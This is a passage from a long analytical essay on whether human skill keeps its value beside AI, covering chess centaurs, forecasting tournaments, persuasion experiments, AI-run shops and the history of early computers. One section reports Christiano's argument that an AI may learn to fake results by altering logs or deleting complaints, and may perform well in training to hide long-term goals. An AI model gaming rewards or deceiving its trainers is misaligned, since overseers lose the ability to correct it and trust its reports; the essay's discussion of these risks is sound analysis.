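People could help an engine that played better than they did because they sometimes understood a position better and could correct its estimate of who was winning. Engines have to estimate because they can't check every possible continuation. If each position allows about 30 moves, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns. Stockfish can examine about 60 million positions a second, so checking them all would take about 114 days. Engines skip most of the bad moves and look much further ahead than this, but they still have to stop somewhere.

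Human help mattered most in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and can spend days on a move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives examples from his own games. In one, the engines of the time wanted him to castle and keep an extra pawn. He saw that his opponent could then block the dark squares, which would make the pawn useless, so he moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win.

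In 2017 Edwards surprised the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a bishop move that nobody had played before. A quick engine search suggested it lost a piece. Edwards had thought of the move himself and used an engine to confirm it worked. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions, but its neural network evaluated them much better, improving on the kind of judgement that people had been supplying. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine with a similar design, appeared within months and won the engine championship in 2019. Stockfish regained the title in 2020 with a neural network of its own.

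Edwards says his work then became much harder. In a game from the world championship final that began in 2020, he spent about 40 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

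### Correspondence chess in the 2020s

Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of the opponents he beat had apparently entered the wrong move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards also spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win another game.

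Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws in the next final and only ten wins, all because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. For the 34th final, the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part and started with 15. Tani (2026), in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, notes that 54% of the final's games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

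| World championship final | Games | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–22) | 120, without the player who forfeited | 1 |
| 33rd (2022–25) | 136 | 0 |
| 34th (began December 2024) | About 57 finished out of 105 | 0 |

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments. Nickel has organised a trial of a scoring system that gives a player more credit for a draw with extra material on the board. In another new event, games start from unbalanced openings. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, Williamson (2025) looked forward to playing in a tournament with fewer draws. People still want to play. Entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by about 23% in 2026.

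### When the human contribution ended

In games that last a few hours, the human contribution was clear in 2005, doubtful by 2013 and no longer visible in 2017. In correspondence chess, a human idea could still decide a game in 2017, but this had almost stopped happening by 2020–22. The most likely reason is the spread of neural-network engines between 2018 and 2020. After Deep Blue's victory, people remained useful for about 16 to 20 years in the faster games and 20 to 25 in correspondence games. Amodei's figure is about right for the faster games and slightly low for correspondence.

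Kasparov said in 2017 that a centaur, a human playing with an engine, could still beat the best machines if it had the right operator. The draws in correspondence chess don't disprove his claim, because both players have engines. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two very strong sides will draw even if one is slightly better.

To test whether people still add anything, centaurs would have to play the same engine on its own, with equal computers and equal time. If the centaur won 3% of the games, lost 2% and drew the rest, it would take about 2,000 games to distinguish this from luck. A correspondence final has at most 136 games and lasts two years or more. We therefore can't rule out a tiny human contribution, although one that small would hardly ever decide a title.

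The human in a centaur team can always match the engine's strength by playing the engine's top move every time. As engines improve, the human's best policy gets closer to never overriding the engine.

### Who won when everyone had an engine

Krakowski and colleagues studied which skills separate winners from losers once both sides have engines. They found 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments and collected their results from 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017, including their ordinary games. In the engine tournaments, programs chose every move, but people picked the engine, adjusted its settings and prepared its library of openings.

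| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main model | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length (moves by each side) | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Effect of a higher chess rating on the chance of winning | +22 percentage points | Almost none | No clear effect |

The last row compares players whose ratings differ by one standard deviation, which was 183 points. In ordinary games the higher-rated player was also about 16 percentage points less likely to lose, but in centaur games the difference was only about two percentage points. Engines also reduced mistakes, with players making about a sixth as many clearly bad moves in centaur games as in ordinary ones.

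The strength of a player's engine made no visible difference either. Few players had a much better engine than their opponents, because anyone could download one of the best for free or buy one for about $60. Engine strength would surely have mattered if one side had used a program ten years older than the other's.

A record one standard deviation better in earlier centaur games raised a player's chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect of chess rating in ordinary games. Using past results to predict later ones is slightly circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

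This skill had little to do with being good at chess. Krakowski and colleagues found no relation between the two in centaur games and a negative one in engine games, where a chess rating 100 points higher went with an engine-handling score about six points lower. The negative result comes from only 84 games and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The method also compares each player with themselves over time, so it shows whether people who improved at chess also improved at handling engines, not how a grandmaster compares with an amateur.

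Krakowski and colleagues traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten of them had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their ratings averaged 1,994, below the level that the US Chess Federation calls "expert".

So the advantage moved to other people, as the second view predicts, but it wasn't worth much money. The main series of freestyle tournaments paid out €132,000 in total between 2005 and 2008. The two players in the 2024 world championship, who had no engines at the board, shared $2.5 million.

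The players in the study had an average rating of just over 1,800, which is typical of a club player, so the results don't show how well someone like Carlsen would do as a centaur. Stronger players took part at first, but the average rating in centaur events fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 by 2014. Krakowski and colleagues believe the strong players left because their chess skill no longer helped them. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at 2005 to 2008. The engine-game findings depend on very few games, and the data end in 2017, before engines like AlphaZero became widely available.

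None of the centaurs in the study played against an unaided engine, which is the study's biggest limitation for dating the human contribution. Some people got better results than others, but this could mean either that the more successful ones improved on their engines' play or that the less successful ones made it worse.

### Chess without engines

Chess skill has kept its value where the rules exclude engines. In the ninth game of the 2026 world championship, Gukesh D was two points behind Javokhir Sindarov. Both ran very short of time, and Gukesh was close to losing when Sindarov blundered on move 32. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) reports that they agreed a draw nine moves later. An engine on a phone could have shown either of them a better move, but spectators wanted to see what the two men would do without one. Being better than other human players therefore remains valuable, provided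 that organisers can prevent cheating.

The game's prestige has survived too. ChessBase's *Chess on a CV wins 13 to 1 with senior managers* (2026) describes a British survey of 2,204 adults. Among senior managers and professionals, 52.8% said they would be more likely to hire someone who listed chess on a CV than an equally qualified candidate who didn't, and 4.1% said less likely. The company World Chess commissioned the survey, and people may not hire the way they say they would. Still, few of these managers and professionals seem to think chess is a pointless skill because computers play it better.

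### Learning from the machine

Engines also made people better at chess. A serious player needs strong opponents to practise against, and these were scarce in many places. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until the late 1980s. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to estimate the computers' effect, with data on more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

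They found that Western European players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and that players in the Soviet Union and its successor states began catching up after 1989. Much else changed there after 1989, so the timing alone would be weak evidence. But early chess computers were more useful for practising with the white pieces than with the black, and players improved more with white. Political or economic upheaval would probably have affected results with both colours equally.

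Players benefited only while the computer was better than them, so weaker players gained first. The benefit was also larger for people with few chess events nearby. As a result, the gap between strong and weak players narrowed. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* also reports that disadvantaged players gained more. It summarises the published version of the research, which covers 20,000 players and half a million games.

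However, Gaessler and Piezunka found that people who trained with chess computers were worse at taking advantage of human opponents' blunders. The computers never got tired or lost concentration, so these players saw fewer such blunders in training.

Top players have continued to improve. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* discusses a study by Strittmatter and colleagues that compared moves from 125 years of professional tournaments with Stockfish's choices. The share of matching moves rose throughout and began to rise faster among players born after about 1980. Stafford attributes the faster rise to these players having superhuman chess programs at home while they were still learning. This explanation doesn't quite fit the oldest of them, who were already 17 when Deep Blue won, but weaker programs could have helped them too.

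Something similar happened in Go after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The moves became significantly better once superhuman programs existed. Players also tried more moves nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

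Some of the improvement in both games may come from professionals memorizing the openings that engines play most often. The Go study also has no comparison like the one between Western Europe and the Soviet Union, because professionals everywhere got the programs at about the same time. But new moves are some evidence that players did more than copy old patterns.

Experts who played better after training with engines were not necessarily better off, because their rivals could train with the same engines. The gap between players narrowed in the chess data, which suggests that some of the strongest players lost part of their lead.

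### How far other work resembles chess

Chess has fixed rules and clear results, and trying out a move takes almost no time or resources, so AlphaZero could learn from tens of millions of games against itself. Nobody can run a company or fight a war millions of times to see which decisions work. People may therefore remain useful alongside machines for longer in business or war than they did in chess, at least until developers find a way to train AI with fewer trials.

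Because chess games have clear results, centaurs also got feedback that most people who work with AI lack. They lost games and rating points when they were wrong to overrule the engine, but a manager who overrules an AI system may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

Since the rules of chess don't change, players who lost their advantage in choosing moves could not take up a new part of the game. Workers in other occupations have more room to change what they do. Krakowski and colleagues mention the fragrance industry, where AI has taken over some of the work of designing scents, but perfumers still work with data scientists because machines can't smell a perfume and predict how people will feel about it. However, chess players can stay in competitions that ban engines, while a firm whose rivals use AI usually has no market where AI is banned.

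In chess, extra skill also adds almost nothing to the score once both sides play well enough to draw. This is one reason differences between centaurs disappeared from the results, but other activities need not have this limit. In a market, a company that makes slightly better decisions than its rivals may keep gaining customers, so a small improvement from a human or a better AI system could stay valuable there even if an equally small improvement would no longer win chess games.

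## Does more cognitive ability help with long-range plans and persuasion?

Extra skill stopped deciding correspondence chess once both sides could hold a draw. Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to matter little in long-range strategy for a different reason: the future is too unpredictable for a better planner to predict much further ahead. If they are right, an AI that outclassed every general and chief executive would have little advantage over people with good AI tools. But if machines can surpass people at strategy as completely as they did at arithmetic, the calculator is a misleading precedent for how much that would matter.

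### Christiano's reply

In the longest comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately sticking to such tasks could postpone the worst dangers. But he was not convinced by the argument against the second hypothesis, that in key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Barak and Edelman had argued that companies would gain little by using AI for long-range planning. Christiano replied that powerful AIs might acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted to use them for planning.

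Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for good results in the first hour after release. The AI may learn to fake those results, for example by altering logs or deleting complaints. A month later, the company finds out and trains the AI to stop. The AI may then learn not to tamper at all, or to avoid only tampering that someone would discover within a month. In the second case, the company's correction has extended the AI's planning horizon from an hour to a month. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of 2022.

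His other argument was that an AI that already had a long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, because otherwise training would change its goal. Good work on short tasks would therefore be poor evidence that its goals were short-term. He gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

Edelman answered both arguments in the comments, where he posts as benedelman. He thought companies would act against tampering because they would suffer much of the harm themselves, as they do with a dishonest employee. He contrasted this with carbon emissions, which mostly harm other people. Another commenter objected that a company could train away the visible symptoms with little effort and believe it had solved the problem.

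Edelman found the story about hidden goals plausible but speculative. He argued that for the essay to be wrong, AIs would have to deceive their trainers "all the time", since otherwise people could use the ones that didn't. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, but doubted that people could always tell which AIs were safe.

Barak suggested dividing the work among AIs with separate, measurable goals, so that one writes code and another looks for bugs. Christiano thought this might well work, even with AIs somewhat better than people. He compared it to having people who know nothing about software supervise senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. He could accept a claim that the essay's approach had a 75% chance of avoiding the problem, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

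None of this requires an AI to plan better than people. The essay describes a contest between a hostile AI and people with AI tools, and an AI with ordinary foresight could win it if the tools were also working against their users. Christiano's reply therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence helps with long-range plans.

### Chief executives' test scores

Several commenters criticized the essay's use of Swedish test scores, which show that the heads of large firms are clever but not exceptionally so. One argument was that firms also choose leaders for experience, charisma and other traits, which lowers the average score on any single trait even if every trait matters.

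Suppose firms choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of people on the total of ten equally important, unrelated traits. These leaders would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4 ÷ √10, or about 1.1, on each trait. Their intelligence would look unimpressive even though it mattered as much as each other trait. An AI ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in the other nine traits would score 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2, on the total, nearly as high as the chosen leaders. A chosen leader whose intelligence rose by ten standard deviations would score far above the other leaders.

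The example assumes that each extra unit of intelligence helps as much as the one before, which Barak and Edelman doubt. But it shows that we'd see moderate scores among leaders whether or not they are right. One commenter also cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data. It found that firm size and pay both rose steadily with a chief executive's cognitive ability, though the effect was not very large.

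benedelman conceded that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He added that even if cleverer leaders did better, ordinary leaders might get the same benefit from AI tools. Barak accepted that something might change at an IQ of 1,000, but said there was no evidence for it. That is true, but nor could there be any evidence from people, since nobody has an IQ anywhere near 1,000.

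He also doubted that leadership is a general talent like skill at chess, since Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at his other computer company, NeXT. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied that brilliant mathematicians also prove one theorem and fail to prove the next, which doesn't mean they lack talent.

### How far ahead weather forecasters can see

The essay's comparison with weather is easier to test, because weather services have measured their own accuracy for decades. They have gained about one day of useful forecast per decade, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), so a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Over the same period, the fastest computers became more than a hundred times faster each decade. Faster computers explain only part of the gain, because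 satellites and better methods also contributed.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however powerful the computer. Forecasters usually put it at about two weeks. Errors in the smallest features of the atmosphere grow fastest, so measuring a whole storm more accurately may extend a forecast by days, while measuring a single gust more accurately extends it by only minutes. If successive improvements added four days, then two, then one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

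Machine learning has recently provided a new way to test this limit. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from about 40 years of weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts to bring the forecasts closer to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than guesswork beyond 30 days. They concluded that forecasters could predict the weather well over two weeks ahead if they knew the starting conditions accurately enough.

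Forecasters don't have hindsight, and the adjustments may have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as bad measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by 21% at most. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast has the same defect, it would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has shown that forecasters can exceed it in practice.

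Weather is thus a good example of what Barak and Edelman have in mind, but strategy may not resemble it. Kosoy pointed out that weather keeps returning to a seasonal average, whereas wealth and technology accumulate. If one country's economy grows by 5% a year and another's by 7%, after 30 years they will be 4.3 and 7.6 times their original size. The second country's leaders can end up far ahead without foreseeing any particular event.

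Barak replied that any long-run outcome has a predictable part, which simple rules capture well, and a chaotic part, which is just noise. This seems right about forecasting the outcome. A simple rule may predict that the faster-growing country will end up richer, but the other country can't use that rule to work out how to grow at 7%.

A planner can also correct mistakes along the way, which a weather forecaster can't. A driver doesn't need to predict the traffic an hour ahead to reach the other side of a city. An AI with no special foresight might win a ten-year contest by making slightly better decisions every week. Barak and Edelman would answer that people can use AI for the weekly decisions too. If so, the result depends much less on the limits of foresight than on whether people get equally good AI and can trust it.

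### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are closer to strategy than weather forecasting is, because many of the questions depend on what governments and companies decide. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools" (quoted in a reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil). They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

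The usual human standard for forecasting is the superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in tournaments that Tetlock helped run. ForecastBench compares them with AI on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

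The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best AI, or about a year of AI progress at the pace of the time. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, has language models search for news, make separate forecasts and combine them.

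AI did best on questions that ForecastBench generates automatically from statistics such as share prices and records of armed conflict. On a preliminary ranking for these questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system scored ahead of the superforecasters on those too, the first AI to do so, but the differences were small and could be due to chance.

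The human side of the comparison has a serious problem. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human standard stays fixed while AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that the estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

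Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price. If a market gives an event a 62% chance, anyone can answer 62% and do well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. None beat it after a correction for the number of tests, without which some would appear to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

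A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still have information the price doesn't reflect, in which case combining the two would beat the price alone. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested for this across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The leading models added almost no information, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though this is based on only one round of human forecasts. If that result holds up, people and AI may get similar scores for different reasons.

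Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a fairer comparison by asking people and AI bots at the same time. It pays forecasters with excellent records, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the questions it gives to the bots, then scores a team of the best bots against the Pros as a team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 41% instead of 50%.

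| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | not significant |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

(The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally skilled.) The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the summer. Four Pros still finished ahead of every bot in the summer, but Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

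Bots have also done well in Metaculus's public tournament. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was leading the Summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best person's 621, and AI held half of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who now works with a company that makes forecasting AI, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, claiming that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

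On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. AI has caught up with teams of trained people but has not clearly passed them. When Narayanan and Kapoor made the prediction, the Pros had a large lead, and nearly all of it disappeared within about a year. The tournaments are not an exact test of the prediction, because they cover economics and technology as well as geopolitics.

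The phrase "simple automated tools" could make the prediction hard to disprove. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If such an assistant counts as a simple tool, people can always match an AI by copying its answer, as a centaur can play the engine's move. The prediction is more interesting if the phrase covers only tools such as a spreadsheet or a program that averages forecasts.

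The results are less informative about Barak and Edelman's claim. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The quarterly tournaments can't test forecasts over several years either. AI might have levelled off near the best people because much better forecasts aren't possible, or it might still be improving through the human range, as chess engines did in the 1990s. If bots are well ahead of the Pros by the end of 2027, the idea of a ceiling near human ability will be wrong even for short-range questions.

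The failure to beat market prices is some evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. But market prices are a demanding standard, and they can become more accurate as forecasters improve, because each price combines the knowledge of many traders, some of whom may use AI.

### Changing people's minds

On persuasion, Barak and Edelman offered only the joke about the dog and the bone, and no data. One commenter on the essay replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a dog's bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. The commenter had also attended persuasion workshops, where many people struggled because they had to keep several ideas in mind at once.

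The largest experiment on AI persuasion supports a modest version of the reply. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. General ability helped, with each tenfold increase in training computation shifting opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with facts and evidence, made a larger difference. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

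Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interest, rather than just change their opinion, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them by chat. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. When the aim was to push people towards a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%. The people Claude misled earned less as a result.

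This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but doesn't refute it. The persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or fraudsters, and the quiz takers lost only small sums. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interest, but it seems fair to count the result because most frauds work that way. A better test would pit AI against professional fundraisers or negotiators over several weeks, with enough money at stake to give people good reason to be careful.

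Even a large advantage in a single conversation might not last. People learn to distrust a source that has cheated them, and they can ask another AI for advice. A persuader who needs someone's cooperation for years has to keep that person's trust, which is harder to test in an online experiment than persuasion in a single conversation.

### AI in charge of a shop

The closest thing to a test of an AI chief executive so far is Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in February 2025. In it, an AI runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, for example because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and never recovered.

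In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Newer models did much better in a second phase later that year, though reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded one of them to give away its stock. These results suggest that an AI can be easy to persuade even if it is good at persuading people.

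In a harder version of Vending-Bench, which simulates a full year, the best model in November 2025 turned $500 into about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, so that result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of skill at long-range strategy. Running a shop for a year is mostly a long series of short decisions, which Barak and Edelman expected AI to be good at. A shopkeeper who sets a bad price, for example, sees sales fall within days and can change it. Stronger evidence would be an AI that gave up profit for several months to build a loyal clientele and still earned more overall than good human managers who used AI only for routine work.

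### What result would settle the question

The best evidence would come from the forecasting test described earlier, which compares forecasts from AI, AI-assisted people (ideally superforecasters) and a simple rule. On questions that take five years to resolve, the test could have three results.

| Result at five years | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor people beat the simple rule | The future is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman suppose |
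| AI and people both beat the rule and are about level | Skill helps at long range, but AI has no special advantage |
| AI beats both by about as much as it did at one month | The claim that extra ability stops helping is wrong, at least for forecasting |

The second result would still support their practical conclusion that people with AI tools can compete. Any of the three results would be more convincing if AI were clearly ahead at one month, because an AI that only matches people at short range has no advantage to lose at longer range.

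The test would need several hundred questions. Suppose AI is 0.02 Brier points better, slightly more than the gap between it and superforecasters in the institute's earlier report. If the difference typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, the test would need about 440 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. Questions about world politics are usually related, because one war or recession can decide dozens of them, so the real number would be higher.

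Researchers who started in 2027 would have an answer in 2032, when the AI they had tested would be obsolete. They can't easily save time by testing today's models on past events, because the training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research in which instructing models to answer as if an outcome were unknown failed to remove this advantage. A model trained only on text written before 2015 would avoid the problem if no later text were included by mistake, but it would probably be weaker than one trained on everything.

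Forecasts alone also aren't enough to show whether AI would be better at strategy, because a strategist influences events as well as predicting them. The ten-year trial of paired firms described earlier would test strategy directly, but a three-year trial with shops or small online businesses would cost less and still give investments that lose money at first time to pay off. If the AI-led firms increased their lead each year, that would be strong evidence against Barak and Edelman's case for the human chief executive.

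## When does a capability give its holder an advantage over rivals?

A firm led by people can compete with one led by AI only if it can get AI tools of similar quality. Barak and Edelman assumed it could. That assumption was safe for pocket calculators, which anyone could soon buy, but it is less safe for AI if a few companies or governments can keep the best systems to themselves for long enough to profit from them.

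### Valuable, rare and hard to copy

The standard account of advantage in management research is *resource-based theory*. In its best-known statement, *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991), Jay Barney argued that a resource gives a company a lasting edge only if it is valuable, few rivals have it, and the others can neither copy it nor find a substitute. A delivery company needs lorries, but its competitors have them too, so lorries give it no advantage. A clever way of planning routes may give it one until a rival works out how it is done.

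Barney considered an advantage lasting if it survived after rivals had given up trying to copy it, regardless of how many years that took. He thought this was most likely when a resource came from circumstances nobody could repeat, when outsiders couldn't tell why it worked, or when it depended on relationships among many people. He thought computers alone would not be enough, because rivals could buy them too.

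Richard Priem and John Butler objected in 2001 that the theory is close to circular, because researchers tend to call a resource valuable once its owner has outperformed its rivals. A forecaster has the harder task of judging value in advance. The other conditions are easier to check, since one can count the holders of a capability and measure how long others take to copy it.

Nicholas Carr applied much the same test to information technology in *IT Doesn't Matter* (Harvard Business Review, May 2003). He compared computers to railways and electricity, which gave a few companies an edge while access to these technologies was scarce and then became a cost for everyone. In the 1970s American Hospital Supply let hospitals order through its own computer system, and rivals needed years to match it. By 2003 any distributor could buy similar software. Carr advised companies to spend less on technology,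 let others go first, and worry more about breakdowns than about missed opportunities.

The main reply came from John Seely Brown and John Hagel, who argued that companies gain from computers by changing how they work, which is much harder to copy than the equipment. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) provide good evidence for this in *Americans Do IT Better*. They found that American multinationals in Europe got more productivity out of information technology than other multinationals there did, and traced the difference largely to how they managed their staff.

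Both sides were partly right. Google, which went public a year after Carr's article, built its lead on cheap, standard computers. Chess engines fit both arguments. Once anyone could download a good engine, having one gave players no edge, but some players still used theirs better than others. So even if every country could buy the same AI, some might gain far more from it than others.

### Colossus and ENIAC

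Computers once gave their holder an advantage over rivals. In February 1944, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began using Colossus, an electronic machine built by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, against the cipher the German high command used for teleprinter messages.

The cipher machine had 12 wheels, and the codebreakers had to find each wheel's position at the start of a message. Colossus began with two wheels that had 41 and 31 positions, or 1,271 combinations. For each combination, it read the whole message from a paper tape and counted how often a certain pattern appeared. The right combination usually gave a slightly higher count than chance would. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second, so testing every combination on a 5,000-character message took about 21 minutes. An improved model, ready in June 1944, tested five combinations at once, which cut the time to about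 four minutes.

Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war, and its staff had deciphered about 63 million characters of German messages. Before the Normandy landings, decrypts showed that German commanders still expected the main attack near Calais. It's hard to say how much of this Britain owed to Colossus, because the codebreakers had read some of the messages by hand since 1942 and had other sources too. But from August 1944 the Germans changed the patterns on all the wheels of their cipher machines every day, and hand methods would have been far too slow.

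Germany could have ended Britain's advantage by changing to a better cipher, without building a Colossus of its own. It didn't, because it never learned that Britain was reading the messages. The resource-based theory deals mainly with rivals who copy or replace a resource, but in war and espionage a rival can also make the resource useless. A code-breaking capability may therefore have to stay secret as well as rare.

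The US Army had ENIAC built to calculate firing tables, but the machine wasn't ready until late 1945, after the war ended. Its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The Army announced ENIAC in February 1946, and that summer the University of Pennsylvania taught a course on building such machines. Maurice Wilkes, who attended part of it, had a computer running at Cambridge by May 1949. The Soviet Union had one working in Kyiv by the end of 1950. Britain and the United States had electronic computers nearly to themselves for about five years after ENIAC.

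The United States gained less from its five-year lead in electronic computing than one might expect. Its first hydrogen bomb calculation left out so much physics that an unworkable design looked promising. Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in 1949, before they had an electronic computer. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon with some hydrogen fuel nine months later and a full two-stage bomb in 1955. The Soviet Union made up for much of the difference in computing with spies and people using desk calculators.

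Colossus was available for only the last 15 months of the war, but codebreakers immediately used it on messages that generals were waiting for. The war was over when ENIAC came into use, and although its owners had several more years to use it, their model of the bomb was poor at first.

### How fast AI capabilities spread

The price of AI is falling much faster than the price of early computers did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 75-fold a year when AI had just reached a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium for something new until competitors arrive.

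*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall lower, at five- to tenfold a year. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies may be selling at a loss, and that real work includes failed attempts and human checks, which don't get cheaper as quickly. Even at fivefold a year, something that costs $100,000 today would cost $4,000 in two years.

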